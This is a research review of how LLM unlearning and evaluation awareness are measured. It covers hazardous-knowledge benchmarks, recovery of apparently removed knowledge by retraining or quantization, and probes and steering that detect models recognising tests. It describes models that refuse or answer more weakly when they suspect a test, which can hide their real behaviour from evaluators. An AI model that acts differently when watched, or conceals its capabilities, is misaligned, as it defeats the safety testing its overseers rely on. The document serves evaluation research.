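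The multiple-choice scores of both methods are also open to doubt. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered models were trained without most of the hazardous biology, yet the published results imply that they scored about 40% on the full set of WMDP biology questions (author's own calculation), probably with help from clues in the answer options. NPO and RMU lowered Llama's score to about 12 points below that, so whatever knowledge they removed, they probably also disrupted its handling of the options. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and training.

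One partial remedy is to report how often replies are incoherent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that its forgetting score rewards any failure to reproduce the answer, including degenerate text. Its models refused none of 400 questions about the forget set, so the apparent forgetting came from degenerate or otherwise wrong replies. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the percentage of gibberish for each method and finds none after training on "I don't know" replies.

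In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) remove much of the general damage before comparing methods. They blend the weights of the original and unlearned models until performance on ordinary data recovers, then measure how much of the target knowledge is left. Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying the strength of three methods. When general ability stayed at a reasonable level, RMU produced more forgetting than SimNPO, a close relative of NPO. SimNPO could drive the forgetting scores to zero, but with more damage to other abilities.

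### Refusing and playing the novice

After DPO, the model's open-answer score fell from 0.70 to 0.24, but its results on GSM8K and an instruction-following test stayed close to the original model's, so its ability to write was intact. Fan and colleagues also report that multiple-choice accuracy fell less under the rejection methods than under the other families of methods.

One would expect this if DPO mainly trained the model to decline to answer. WMDP has no "I don't know" option, so the software records a letter even when the model would have declined in a free-form response. The multiple-choice test can therefore still detect some of the knowledge that the model withholds, whereas the open-answer test scores a refusal as a lack of knowledge. A developer who used only the open-answer test could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

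ELM, short for "erasing via language modeling", trains a model to match the output it would have produced after a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons". After this training, 38% of open answers still had the right content, over half of the original level, and the model showed almost no resistance to prompts designed to extract the knowledge. Even where the score fell, the results are hard to interpret. A fluent wrong answer usually suggests missing knowledge, but ELM trains the model to imitate someone who lacks it, and neither test distinguishes imitated ignorance from real ignorance.

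### Storing the weights less precisely

Fan and colleagues also tried quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. Rounding cannot add knowledge, so if a score recovers afterwards, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

The MUSE benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten a set of books. After a model was trained to forget them with the unlearning method NPO, it scored 2.1 out of 100 for knowledge of the books, but the score rose to 30.3 when the researchers reduced the model's weights to four bits. The original score showed only that the model did not produce the answers, since a lower-precision copy of the same model produced many more of them.

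Rounding damaged the RMU model generally. Its score on the same books fell from 24.4 to 8.2, and its score on the material it was supposed to keep fell from 59.6 to 25.8. The first drop alone would have looked like better forgetting.

WMDP scores barely changed. NPO stayed at 0.28 and RMU went from 0.27 to 0.26, while RMU's MMLU score fell from 0.60 to 0.56. This lack of recovery is only weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was removed, although recovery would have been strong evidence that it had survived. Fan and colleagues note that MUSE, unlike WMDP, first trains the model on the material it will later unlearn, and knowledge from that brief training may respond differently to rounding.

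### Uneven removal in cybersecurity

A single score can also hide differences between subjects. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used cognitive diagnosis, a method teachers use to estimate which parts of a subject a pupil has mastered. Each question comes with a list of the concepts it requires. A statistical model estimates each pupil's mastery of every concept and each question's difficulty to predict which questions the pupil gets right. Lang, Guo and colleagues treated versions of two language models, saved at different stages of unlearning, as the pupils.

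Their benchmark, UNCD-Cyber, has about 34,000 questions on 13 areas of cyberattack, such as reconnaissance and gaining initial access. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and seven doctoral students checked them. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods, some of which combined gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO) with training on retained text.

Two versions of Llama-3-8B had similar accuracy after unlearning, 56.3% with a form of gradient ascent and 57.4% with a form of NPO. The first had mainly lost knowledge of how attackers acquire resources, while the second had declined in several areas. Another NPO variant lowered overall accuracy from 62.0% to 50.1% but left reconnaissance largely unaffected, so that model is about as useful as before to someone who needs help only with reconnaissance.

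Format damage is unlikely to explain these patterns, since the format was the same throughout and damage to it should affect every area. The areas may be separate abilities, as the distinct-capabilities reading holds. The forget set may also have covered some areas better than others, and unlearning can hardly target knowledge that the set doesn't contain. *SHRED* (2026) found such uneven coverage in WMDP when it searched the accompanying forget text for distinctive words from the correct answers. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of biology answers but only 46.1% of cybersecurity answers, and many of those matches were accidental.

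Averaging mastery across the areas adds little, because the average correlates with plain accuracy at 0.93 and 0.96 under the two main diagnostic models. The useful information is in the profile, which gives mastery for each area. But the profile depends on the model giving meaningful answers, and some of the unlearned models were barely working. Gradient ascent alone cut Llama's accuracy to 13.9% and its fluency on MT-Bench to 1.00, the lowest mark. A model that merely lacked the knowledge should score about 25% on these questions by guessing. A score so far below that means the model either often failed to give a valid answer or was steering away from the right one, so a mastery estimate based on its answers is poor evidence of what it knows.

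The ideal score is not always 25% either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers checked 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged 20 to be harmless. A model that kept its original 58% accuracy on those 20 and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. Lowering the score further would mean removing knowledge that the developer had no reason to remove.

### Right answers in different words

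Li, Wang and colleagues found a failure that makes unlearning look more effective than it is and leaves the model fluent. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. One question is which language an author usually writes in. The original model replied that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with NPO, the model still named English, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

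The automated scores suggested that the model had forgotten most of this. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference in the same order, fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06. Li, Wang and colleagues call this apparent forgetting "spurious unlearning".

Their explanation is that the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. If training makes one reply less probable, others must become more probable, and most of the increase goes to replies the model already favoured. Suppose a model gives the reference sentence 60% of the time, a correct paraphrase 30% and a wrong answer 10%. Unlearning cuts the reference sentence to 6%, and the other two replies share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities. The paraphrase rises to about 70%, so the model is still right about 76% of the time,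 down from 90% (author's own example).

To check this, the researchers sampled replies from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the replies the original model had favoured became more probable at first. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, but NPO kept them. A language-model judge also found that the NPO model's replies were closer in meaning to the original replies than were the replies of a model that had never learned the facts.

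Fan and colleagues' open-answer test is less vulnerable to this problem, because a paraphrase can entail the reference answer. Wang, Han and colleagues tested whether metrics rank unlearned models consistently before and after attempts to recover the knowledge, and ROUGE-L did badly. They recommend extraction strength, which measures how much of the reference text a model must be given before it reproduces the rest. But the model must reproduce the exact words, so one that gave the reply about writing in English could still be counted as having forgotten the answer.

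NPO failed in opposite ways in the two studies, leaving a small model fluent and still informative about invented authors, but leaving Llama incoherent on hazardous biology. The studies differed in model size, material and strength of training, so a developer can't assume which kind of error an NPO score will contain.

### Whether derived capabilities must be tested

All these tests cover only the material that the developer tried to remove. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that such tests are not enough, because training on a set of documents can produce a derived capability, a skill that extends beyond the documents. Their main example is a model trained without permission on mathematical solutions written by another company's model. After "unlearning", it might refuse every question in that collection but still be better at mathematics because of that training.

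They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. If the retrained model lacks the extra mathematical skill, the unlearned model should lack it too. They therefore want evaluators to add tasks that draw on the suspected skill and compare the unlearned model's results with the retrained model's. By their definition, WMDP measures how well a capability is suppressed rather than unlearned.

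The argument also applies to hazardous biology. Unlearning might remove the facts in a set of virology papers but leave the troubleshooting skill that the papers also taught. Questions based on the papers would not reveal the remaining skill, so the developer would need to test the model on new troubleshooting problems.

One objection is that a model does no harm if it reliably withholds the answer. Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding it is often sufficient when the aim is only to control what users see. Withholding is less reassuring when users can retrain the model or find prompts that get around the safeguard.

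A second objection is that the retrained model needed for comparison is impractical to produce. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining a modern language model from scratch computationally infeasible, which is why evaluators use proxies. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can retrain a smaller model, or use a version saved before the material was introduced, provided they state what it stands for. The filtering experiments show that this is possible at about seven billion parameters. Without such a reference, good troubleshooting after unlearning is weak evidence that the targeted knowledge remains, because the skill may have come from ordinary biology.

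The retrained model is also an imperfect standard. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the retained data may contain information related to what was removed, and that the retrained model depends on one training recipe. If the remaining data are enough to teach a dangerous skill, the retrained model will have that skill, and an unlearned model that matches it perfectly will be just as dangerous. Yoon and colleagues would call that successful unlearning and treat any stricter goal as a matter of policy.

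The case for testing new tasks is stronger than the case for treating a model retrained without the removed data as the goal. Someone who must delete unauthorised data needs their model to match the retrained one, but a developer trying to prevent a biological attack needs the dangerous skill to be low in absolute terms. That developer can use the retrained model mainly to learn how a model that lacks the knowledge but is otherwise unimpaired scores on each test.

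### Sorting the disagreements

The evidence supports a fairly firm explanation for some of these splits but not for others.

| Disagreement | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| DPO cuts correct open answers by two thirds, but multiple-choice accuracy holds up better than under other methods | Measure-specific: the model declines to answer |
| On TOFU, NPO's word-overlap score collapses while the answer stays correct | Measure-specific: the wording changed |
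| On Llama, NPO leaves far fewer correct open answers than RMU at the same multiple-choice score | Partly measurement failure, from broken text; the rest is undecided |
| Gradient ascent pushes cybersecurity accuracy far below chance while diagnosis still assigns some mastery | Measurement failure, most likely from invalid answers |
| Unlearning removes some areas of cyberattack and spares others | Undecided between distinct capabilities and gaps in the forget set |
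| ELM keeps over half of the correct open answers and loses the rest | Undecided between lost knowledge and imitation of a novice |

A developer could investigate the cyberattack result by unlearning one area at a time with equally thorough forget sets. Lang and colleagues took a step toward this by writing extra forget data on privilege escalation, the techniques an intruder uses to gain wider access to a system. The model's mastery of that area fell, and its general ability fell slightly. If unlearning one area left the others unchanged, that would be good evidence that the areas are separate.

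The NPO result on Llama is harder to resolve with more questions. The model can neither choose reliably between answer letters nor write a coherent reply, so another test in either format would have the same problem. To find out what knowledge is left in the weights, the developer needs a method that does not depend on the damaged model's answers.

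## Recovery tests and format controls

A recovery test retrains a model briefly after an intervention and checks whether the missing knowledge returns. It can help with models that have become incoherent, because retraining may repair their writing. It can also expose knowledge that a working model still has but doesn't show in its answers. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) took small models that had learned a set of invented facts and lowered the models' scores for the right answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every check that did not involve retraining it or examining its internals, although it had lost none of its knowledge. According to Yang and Yeung, such a model relearns the facts instantly.

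Recovery tests are difficult to interpret because retraining can also add knowledge. If the training data includes the answers, the model will learn them, whether or not it contained them before the test.

### Testing on facts outside the retraining text

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others. Their standard for removal is strict. For example, an unlearning method has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. Formally, the weights and the answer must have zero mutual information, which means that seeing the weights does not help anyone guess the year.

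Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing that *Pac-Man* appeared in 1980 does not help with working out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If unlearning only suppressed the facts as a group, retraining that brings back some of them should bring back the others too. If unlearning erased the facts, the model cannot relearn the tested ones from the retraining text.

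They applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent. When unlearning had reduced the model's general ability only slightly, the retrained unlearned models scored at least 88% as high on facts from the model's original training as the original model did after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only half of its layers, then trained only the other half to suppress them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others.

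An earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues supported the same conclusion. They found that RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and that brief retraining on material outside the forget set raised it back to 62.4%. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* but consider such tests inconclusive.

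*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found substantial recovery. For five unlearning methods, recovery was usually greater on questions that combine several facts than on questions about one. The paper's explanation is that unlearning blocks direct recall of a fact but leaves related facts from which the model can infer it. A model that never learned the fact might infer it the same way, so the higher recovery rate does not show that the fact itself survived.

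*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues took a model that had a capability and trained it to behave like a model that had never had it. The first model regained the capability faster than the second learned it, a difference that their matched behaviour had concealed.

### Calculating the recovered share

Deeb and Roger's 88% is an uncorrected ratio of two scores. It overstates how much knowledge survived, because even a model that never saw the material gets some questions right. In the invented example below, one of the three models never saw the material, and all three get the same retraining.

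| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 72% |
| Treated | 30% | 62% |
| Never trained on the material | 29% | 33% |

Before retraining, the treated model looks almost identical to the one that never saw the material. Afterwards it is 29 points ahead. The recovered share compares this lead with the original model's lead:

recovered share = (treated − never trained) ÷ (original − never trained) = (62 − 33) ÷ (72 − 33) ≈ 74%

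The treated model therefore keeps about three quarters (74%) of the advantage that the original model got from the material. If each model either knows a fact or guesses as well as the never-trained model does, the original knows 58% of the tested facts and the treated model knows 43%, so the treated model still has 74% of the facts the original knows.

The plain ratio would be 62 ÷ 72, or 86%. The two measures differ more when unlearning has mostly worked. If the treated model had finished at 40%, the plain ratio would be 56% but the recovered share only 18%. Even perfect removal would produce a plain ratio of 46%, which would look like a serious failure.

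This matters for a result in which Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays in a short extra round of training, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the plain ratio after retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining. If the original model still scored close to 100%, complete removal would give a ratio of about 31%, so these two methods may have left very little for the test to recover (author's own calculation). Deeb and Roger warn that experiments on facts taught this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from a model's main training.

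The first version of Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment gave the opposite result, with retraining recovering the information. Some names in that version appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery under those two methods disappeared. A small overlap between the retraining and test facts can therefore change the conclusion.

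*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models of linked facts rather than language models, uses a similar measure based on how much each model's score rises. In the example, the treated model rises by 32 points and the never-trained model by 4. Dividing the 28-point difference by the original 41-point gap gives 68%. This version can mislead if an intervention has broken the model. A treated model that climbed from 15% to 33% would show 34% recovery on this measure but zero on the formula based on final scores, because it had only reached the never-trained model's level.

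Either measure needs many questions. If each model in the example answered about 300, the recovered share of 74% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points (author's calculation, assuming independent errors). Deeb and Roger reported each model's best score from several retraining attempts. Taking the best score tends to raise results slightly by chance, so the never-trained model needs the same number of attempts.

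### Why the comparison needs a never-trained model

Feng and colleagues object that a gain after retraining may not come from old knowledge. They tested this with Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark and so could not have been trained on its invented authors. They trained the model on some multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on others, which they describe as being about different people. Its accuracy rose significantly, even though it had no old knowledge to recover.

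Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental regularities shared by the two sets of questions. The model may also have improved at answering multiple-choice questions. A never-trained model benefits from both, so subtracting its score removes most of their effect. The correction is exact only if retraining teaches the treated and never-trained models equally, and a treated model with more background knowledge might learn more from the same text.

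Optimised prompts, another way to try to recover knowledge, raise the same concern. Feng and colleagues calculate that one such prompt could carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers that an earlier study had recovered. The calculation does not show what the prompt actually held. Researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how it could have come to contain most of the other answers unless they came from a model. Feng and colleagues recommend stating an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add.

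A comparison model is useful even when nobody retrains the treated one. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* looked for hidden knowledge in models that answer questions about images, by reordering the answer options. In one setting, unlearned models answered 26% of the forgotten questions wrongly in the original order but correctly in every reordered version. A model retrained without the material did the same on 26% of the questions. Without that comparison, the unlearned models' result could easily have been mistaken for hidden knowledge. The main experiments found no sign of hidden knowledge. In one variant, where training had included shuffled options, the figure was 25% for the unlearned models and 6% for the retrained model, so the null result may not hold for every kind of training.

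### When a never-trained model costs too much

For hazardous biology, a developer could use unlearning to remove the material from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, with their filtered model as an approximate reference. Training a second version of a much larger model may be too expensive.

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to keep the treated model and change the questions. Yang and Yeung wrote extra invented facts of the same kind as the forgotten ones and never taught them to any model. They then compared each unlearned model with the base model, which had not yet learned any invented facts. If the unlearned model's improvement over the base model was larger on the forgotten facts than on the never-taught ones, some knowledge probably remained. The check flagged the models that had not undergone unlearning in all 45 cases, and it accepted models trained without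 the forgotten facts in 44.

In a recovery test, the 33% in the example could come from facts the model never learned. The developer would retrain the treated model on some of the forgotten facts, then test it on other forgotten facts and on those it never learned.

This substitute fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it still knows. On TOFU, a model retrained without data on the forgotten authors had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on answers about them, compared with about 8 on never-learned questions. Yang and Yeung's check therefore rejected every unlearned model, and would have rejected even a perfect one. Hazardous biology probably has the same problem, because a model that knows ordinary virology can guess some of the specialised answers. Questions about imaginary viruses would then set the floor too low. In the example where the treated model finished at 40%, lowering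 the floor from 33% to 25% would raise the recovered share from 18% to 32%.

Questions about real findings published after the model's training data ended might be a better substitute. The model can't have read the findings, but it can use ordinary biology to guess the answers. These answers need to be about as easy to guess as the forgotten facts. A developer could check this by testing a smaller model that had seen neither the findings nor the facts.

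Even a true never-trained model is only one outcome of a random process. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt theirs from scratch, the loss on individual facts typically shifted by up to about 0.9 (a factor of 2.5 in probability), and by as much as 2.9 for one family of models. If a treated model differs from its reference by less than these shifts, the difference is not good evidence that knowledge survived.

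The wording of the test questions also matters. Yang and Yeung found that some unlearned models closely matched the never-trained model on the phrasings used in training but still showed knowledge of the facts on new phrasings. There, their loss was 2.82 below the never-trained model's, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

### When the knowledge does not return

A high recovered share is good evidence that knowledge survived, provided the retraining facts are independent of the test facts and the never-trained score is sound. A low share is much weaker evidence of removal, because retraining may have failed to recover knowledge that was still there. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a separate part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not uncover the others even though they were still in the weights.

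Other kinds of failed recovery attempts can also mislead. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried four ways of recovering knowledge that a model had apparently lost: storing its weights less precisely, using two kinds of adversarial prompt, and including examples in the prompt. All four failed, but retraining restored the score. A developer who had stopped after the four failures would have concluded, probably wrongly, that the knowledge was gone.

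Deeb and Roger's method also requires facts that a tester can separate, so it doesn't suit skills. They give the example of coding, where practising some tasks helps with others, even for a model that never had the skill. Troubleshooting a laboratory experiment is similar, since general methods such as changing one condition at a time apply to many problems.

A developer can strengthen a negative result by running the same test on a model known to contain the knowledge in hidden form, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays. If the test recovers the knowledge from that model but not from the treated one, it is more likely that the treatment removed it. Removal still isn't certain, because the knowledge may be hidden differently in the two models.

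### Giving every model practice in the format

Two models may also differ in a test score because one has had more practice with that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined this in 56 language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and 19 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K, than older models trained with the same amount of computing. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Afterwards, neither gap was distinguishable from zero.

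There is strong evidence that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mainly from being better at the multiple-choice format. The gap also disappeared in a cloze version of the test, without any extra practice. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well in cloze form, but a large gap appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Equal practice removed that gap too. The researchers also gave practice to only some of the older models, which created a gap much like the real one, and then closed it by giving practice to all of them.

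The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because practising mathematics problems may teach mathematics as well as the format. Practice on hazardous biology questions would have the same flaw and could restore the capability the developer is trying to measure. But the practice questions that removed the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag came from a set assembled for MMLU. Practice questions apparently need to resemble the test's task more than its subject, so a developer can use harmless ones.

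Suppose an intervention lowers a model's multiple-choice score from 70% to 40% but barely changes its open-answer score. The developer then gives the treated and untreated models the same harmless multiple-choice practice. If they now score 68% and 71%, unfamiliarity with the format probably explained most of the drop. If they score 42% and 72%, it explained almost none of the drop. O'Brien and colleagues got the second kind of result when they ran a check like this on filtered models.

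Equal practice therefore removes disagreement between tests caused by unequal familiarity with their formats. It does not remove disagreement that arises because the tests measure different abilities, a judge is too lenient, or clues in the answer options keep one score from falling below a certain level. The model may also still refuse questions about pathogens, since harmless practice questions may never trigger the refusal.

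Format practice can accidentally become a recovery test for an unlearned model. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary text was enough to undo circuit breaking, so practice on harmless questions might do the same. If the multiple-choice score rises after practice, the developer should also check unpractised formats, such as cloze and open answers. If those scores rise too, this suggests that knowledge has become accessible again; otherwise, the model may only have become better at handling the options. Giving the same practice to a model never trained on the dangerous knowledge would show how much of either rise to expect without it.

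Feng and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they retrained models that had unlearned WMDP's biology. Multiple-choice accuracy largely returned, but cloze accuracy did not, especially in models unlearned with NPO. The retraining may have restored only the ability to pick the right answer letter. But NPO makes hazardous text improbable, so cloze accuracy may have stayed low even where the knowledge survived. They recommend reporting leakage in every format, which would at least prevent a developer from presenting only the favourable result.

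Some gaps between formats would remain even after perfect format practice. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when individual facts became available to a model during training. It considered only formats the model could already handle, and checked whether a fact available in one format had become available in another by the expected point. This happened in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice, 49.7% for open questions and 31.9% for sentence completion. A model can therefore know a fact and be competent in a format, yet fail to produce the fact in that format. An intervention could widen these gaps without affecting general skill at either format, and practice on harmless material would not close them.

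## Awareness of being tested, measured three ways

The biology tests described so far assume that a model responds to a test question as it would to the same question from an ordinary user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. A model that recognises a safety test might refuse a request it would grant to a customer, or give weaker answers about pathogens than it could. Its developer might then release it because of behaviour that appears only in tests. Evaluation awareness therefore counts as a dangerous capability, even though it harms nobody directly.

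Awareness of being tested has already disrupted at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. The capability also seems to grow with model size, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025).

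Proxies for evaluation awareness can move in opposite directions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, the newer Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and points out that a falling rate of spontaneous remarks could mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that it recognises them and no longer says so. Asking the model afterwards doesn't show which is true, because the question itself may prompt a recognition that was absent during the task.

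### Three proxies and a way to intervene

Besides asking the model whether it is being tested, researchers mainly measure its awareness by using a probe, reading what the model writes, and observing how its behaviour changes. A probe scores each prompt by how test-like the model's activations are. Researchers usually report its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

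Stated awareness is the share of outputs in which the model writes something like "this may be a test", usually in the reasoning before its answer. Another language model normally judges which outputs count. The most common measure of behaviour is how often the model refuses harmful requests. Behaviour matters most for safety but is the least specific of the three proxies, because a model may refuse for many reasons unrelated to testing.

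Activation steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to a model's activations while it processes text. Researchers can steer towards evaluation awareness or away from it, then check what happens to the model's words and behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues made similar internal changes to their filtered models. If one underlying awareness drove all three proxies, steering should move each proxy in proportion to its loading on that awareness.

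### A signal that does not predict what models write

Heidari and colleagues compared a probe with stated awareness in six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described use or testing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer they calculated

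v = average of (activations for the "use" prompt − activations for the "test" prompt)

and scored any new prompt by how far its activations pointed along v. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test.

Heidari and colleagues then applied the probe to real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Randomly chosen directions stayed near 0.5, so the result doesn't come from a general property of activations. It might still come from style, because MASK prompts differ from WildChat conversations in topic, wording and length. They consider this unlikely because the 16 pairs matched in those respects. A stronger check would be to rewrite the MASK prompts in the style of ordinary conversations and see whether the probe still separated the two sets.

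To measure stated awareness, they collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks someone is testing it). At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, and nearly all the rest scored 1 (weak or ambiguous hints).

The models' activations therefore distinguish tests from ordinary use, but the models rarely mention the difference. The two proxies, the probe score and the judge's score, also disagree about individual prompts. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was lower than one obtained from random directions.

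Some of this disagreement is measurement failure. If a model states awareness in a share p of its outputs, the rank correlation can't exceed about √(3p(1 − p)), even if those outputs come from exactly the prompts the probe scores as most test-like. The maximum is about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of outputs scored above 0, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where only 0.17% did (author's own calculation). The Nemotron result would therefore have been close to zero however good the probe was. The Olmo3-32B result is more informative, because a correlation well above the random level was possible and did not appear.

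The prompts also limit what the correlation can show. The AUROC measures how well the direction separates benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations, but the correlation is computed only among benchmark prompts. A direction can separate two groups without correctly ranking the members of either.

The choice of judge matters even more. Heidari and colleagues rescored the same outputs with a looser rubric, which asked for a number from 0 to 100 without defining the steps between. On the post-trained Olmo3 models, this judge flagged awareness in 57% to 67% of outputs, compared with 3% to 6% for the stricter one. The researchers then read 80 outputs that only the looser judge had scored highly, and four explicitly mentioned evaluation. In most of the others, the model was working out how to play an assigned role, such as a shop manager hiding a financial problem. The stricter judge is therefore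 more believable, although nobody compared it with human raters. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a model could mistake the effect of the new rubric for a large change in awareness.

### Steering with the same direction

The probe did not predict which outputs would mention testing, but steering towards the "test" end of the same direction made such mentions more common. The judge's average score rose by up to about 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Heidari and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B, which responded irregularly and sometimes returned nothing. Steering towards ordinary use had little visible effect, because stated awareness was already close to zero.

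These results are compatible because they involve changes of different sizes. Steering shows that a large push along the direction can change what a model writes. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the model's average activation. The correlation is based on the much smaller differences that occur naturally between prompts, and other influences may outweigh those.

Steering also doesn't show that the direction represents awareness. Heidari and colleagues derived it partly from sentences about AI evaluators, so adding it might only introduce the topic of evaluation, as a sentence in the prompt would. The experiment needs the same control as the classification result, which is to steer with equal strength along random directions and count how often the model mentions tests.

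### Stated awareness through training

Olmo3's developers released versions of the model from several stages of its training. The base model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses, and preference training applies DPO to pairs of better and worse responses. Finally, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, produces the "Think" model. Heidari and colleagues measured stated awareness at each stage, and again in a later run that allowed longer outputs and always took the most probable next token.

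| Stage | Olmo3-32B | Olmo3-32B, later run | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-7B, later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Preference training | 3.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Think | 6.1% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 6.5% |

In the larger model, stated awareness nearly doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the final stage, but the probe's AUROC levelled off after supervised fine-tuning. The probe directions extracted at the last three stages were also almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). In the smaller model, stated awareness rose only in the later run. The first run cut outputs off at 1,024 tokens, which may have excluded remarks late in a long chain of reasoning.

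One explanation is that the later stages made the model more willing to mention tests without making it better at recognising them. The training data make this plausible for supervised fine-tuning. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the supervised fine-tuning and preference training data. Of the responses that the model learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning, 21% mentioned being tested. A model can learn to mention tests as it learns any other phrasing, so the rise in stated awareness at that stage may be partly specific to that measure.

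Imitation doesn't explain the rise during reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that stated awareness grew by about half during this stage, on average across five safety benchmarks. Models may be learning to anticipate what a grader wants, which would be a real change in recognition. The stable probe doesn't rule this out, because a cosine similarity of 0.998 shows only that the probe's direction stayed nearly the same. The model's activations could still move further along that direction during a test.

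The results for preference training also differ. Bharadwaj and Kirk, using harmful requests, report a sharp fall in stated awareness at that stage, whereas Heidari and colleagues, using honesty prompts, found almost no change in the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect of a training stage on stated awareness may therefore depend on the kind of test.

### Separating awareness from its apparent effects

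Steering models towards evaluation awareness often makes them refuse more, and steering them away from it makes them refuse less. This could be because the models refuse when they think someone is testing them, or because the steering vector overlaps with their internal signal for refusing. If the vector does overlap with that signal, steering would change refusals even if awareness had no effect on them.

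Mediation analysis can separate these possibilities. It divides a treatment's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Here the treatment is a change inside the model, the mediator is awareness and the outcome is refusal. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attempted this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They are a different group from the Feng and colleagues who retrained unlearned models.

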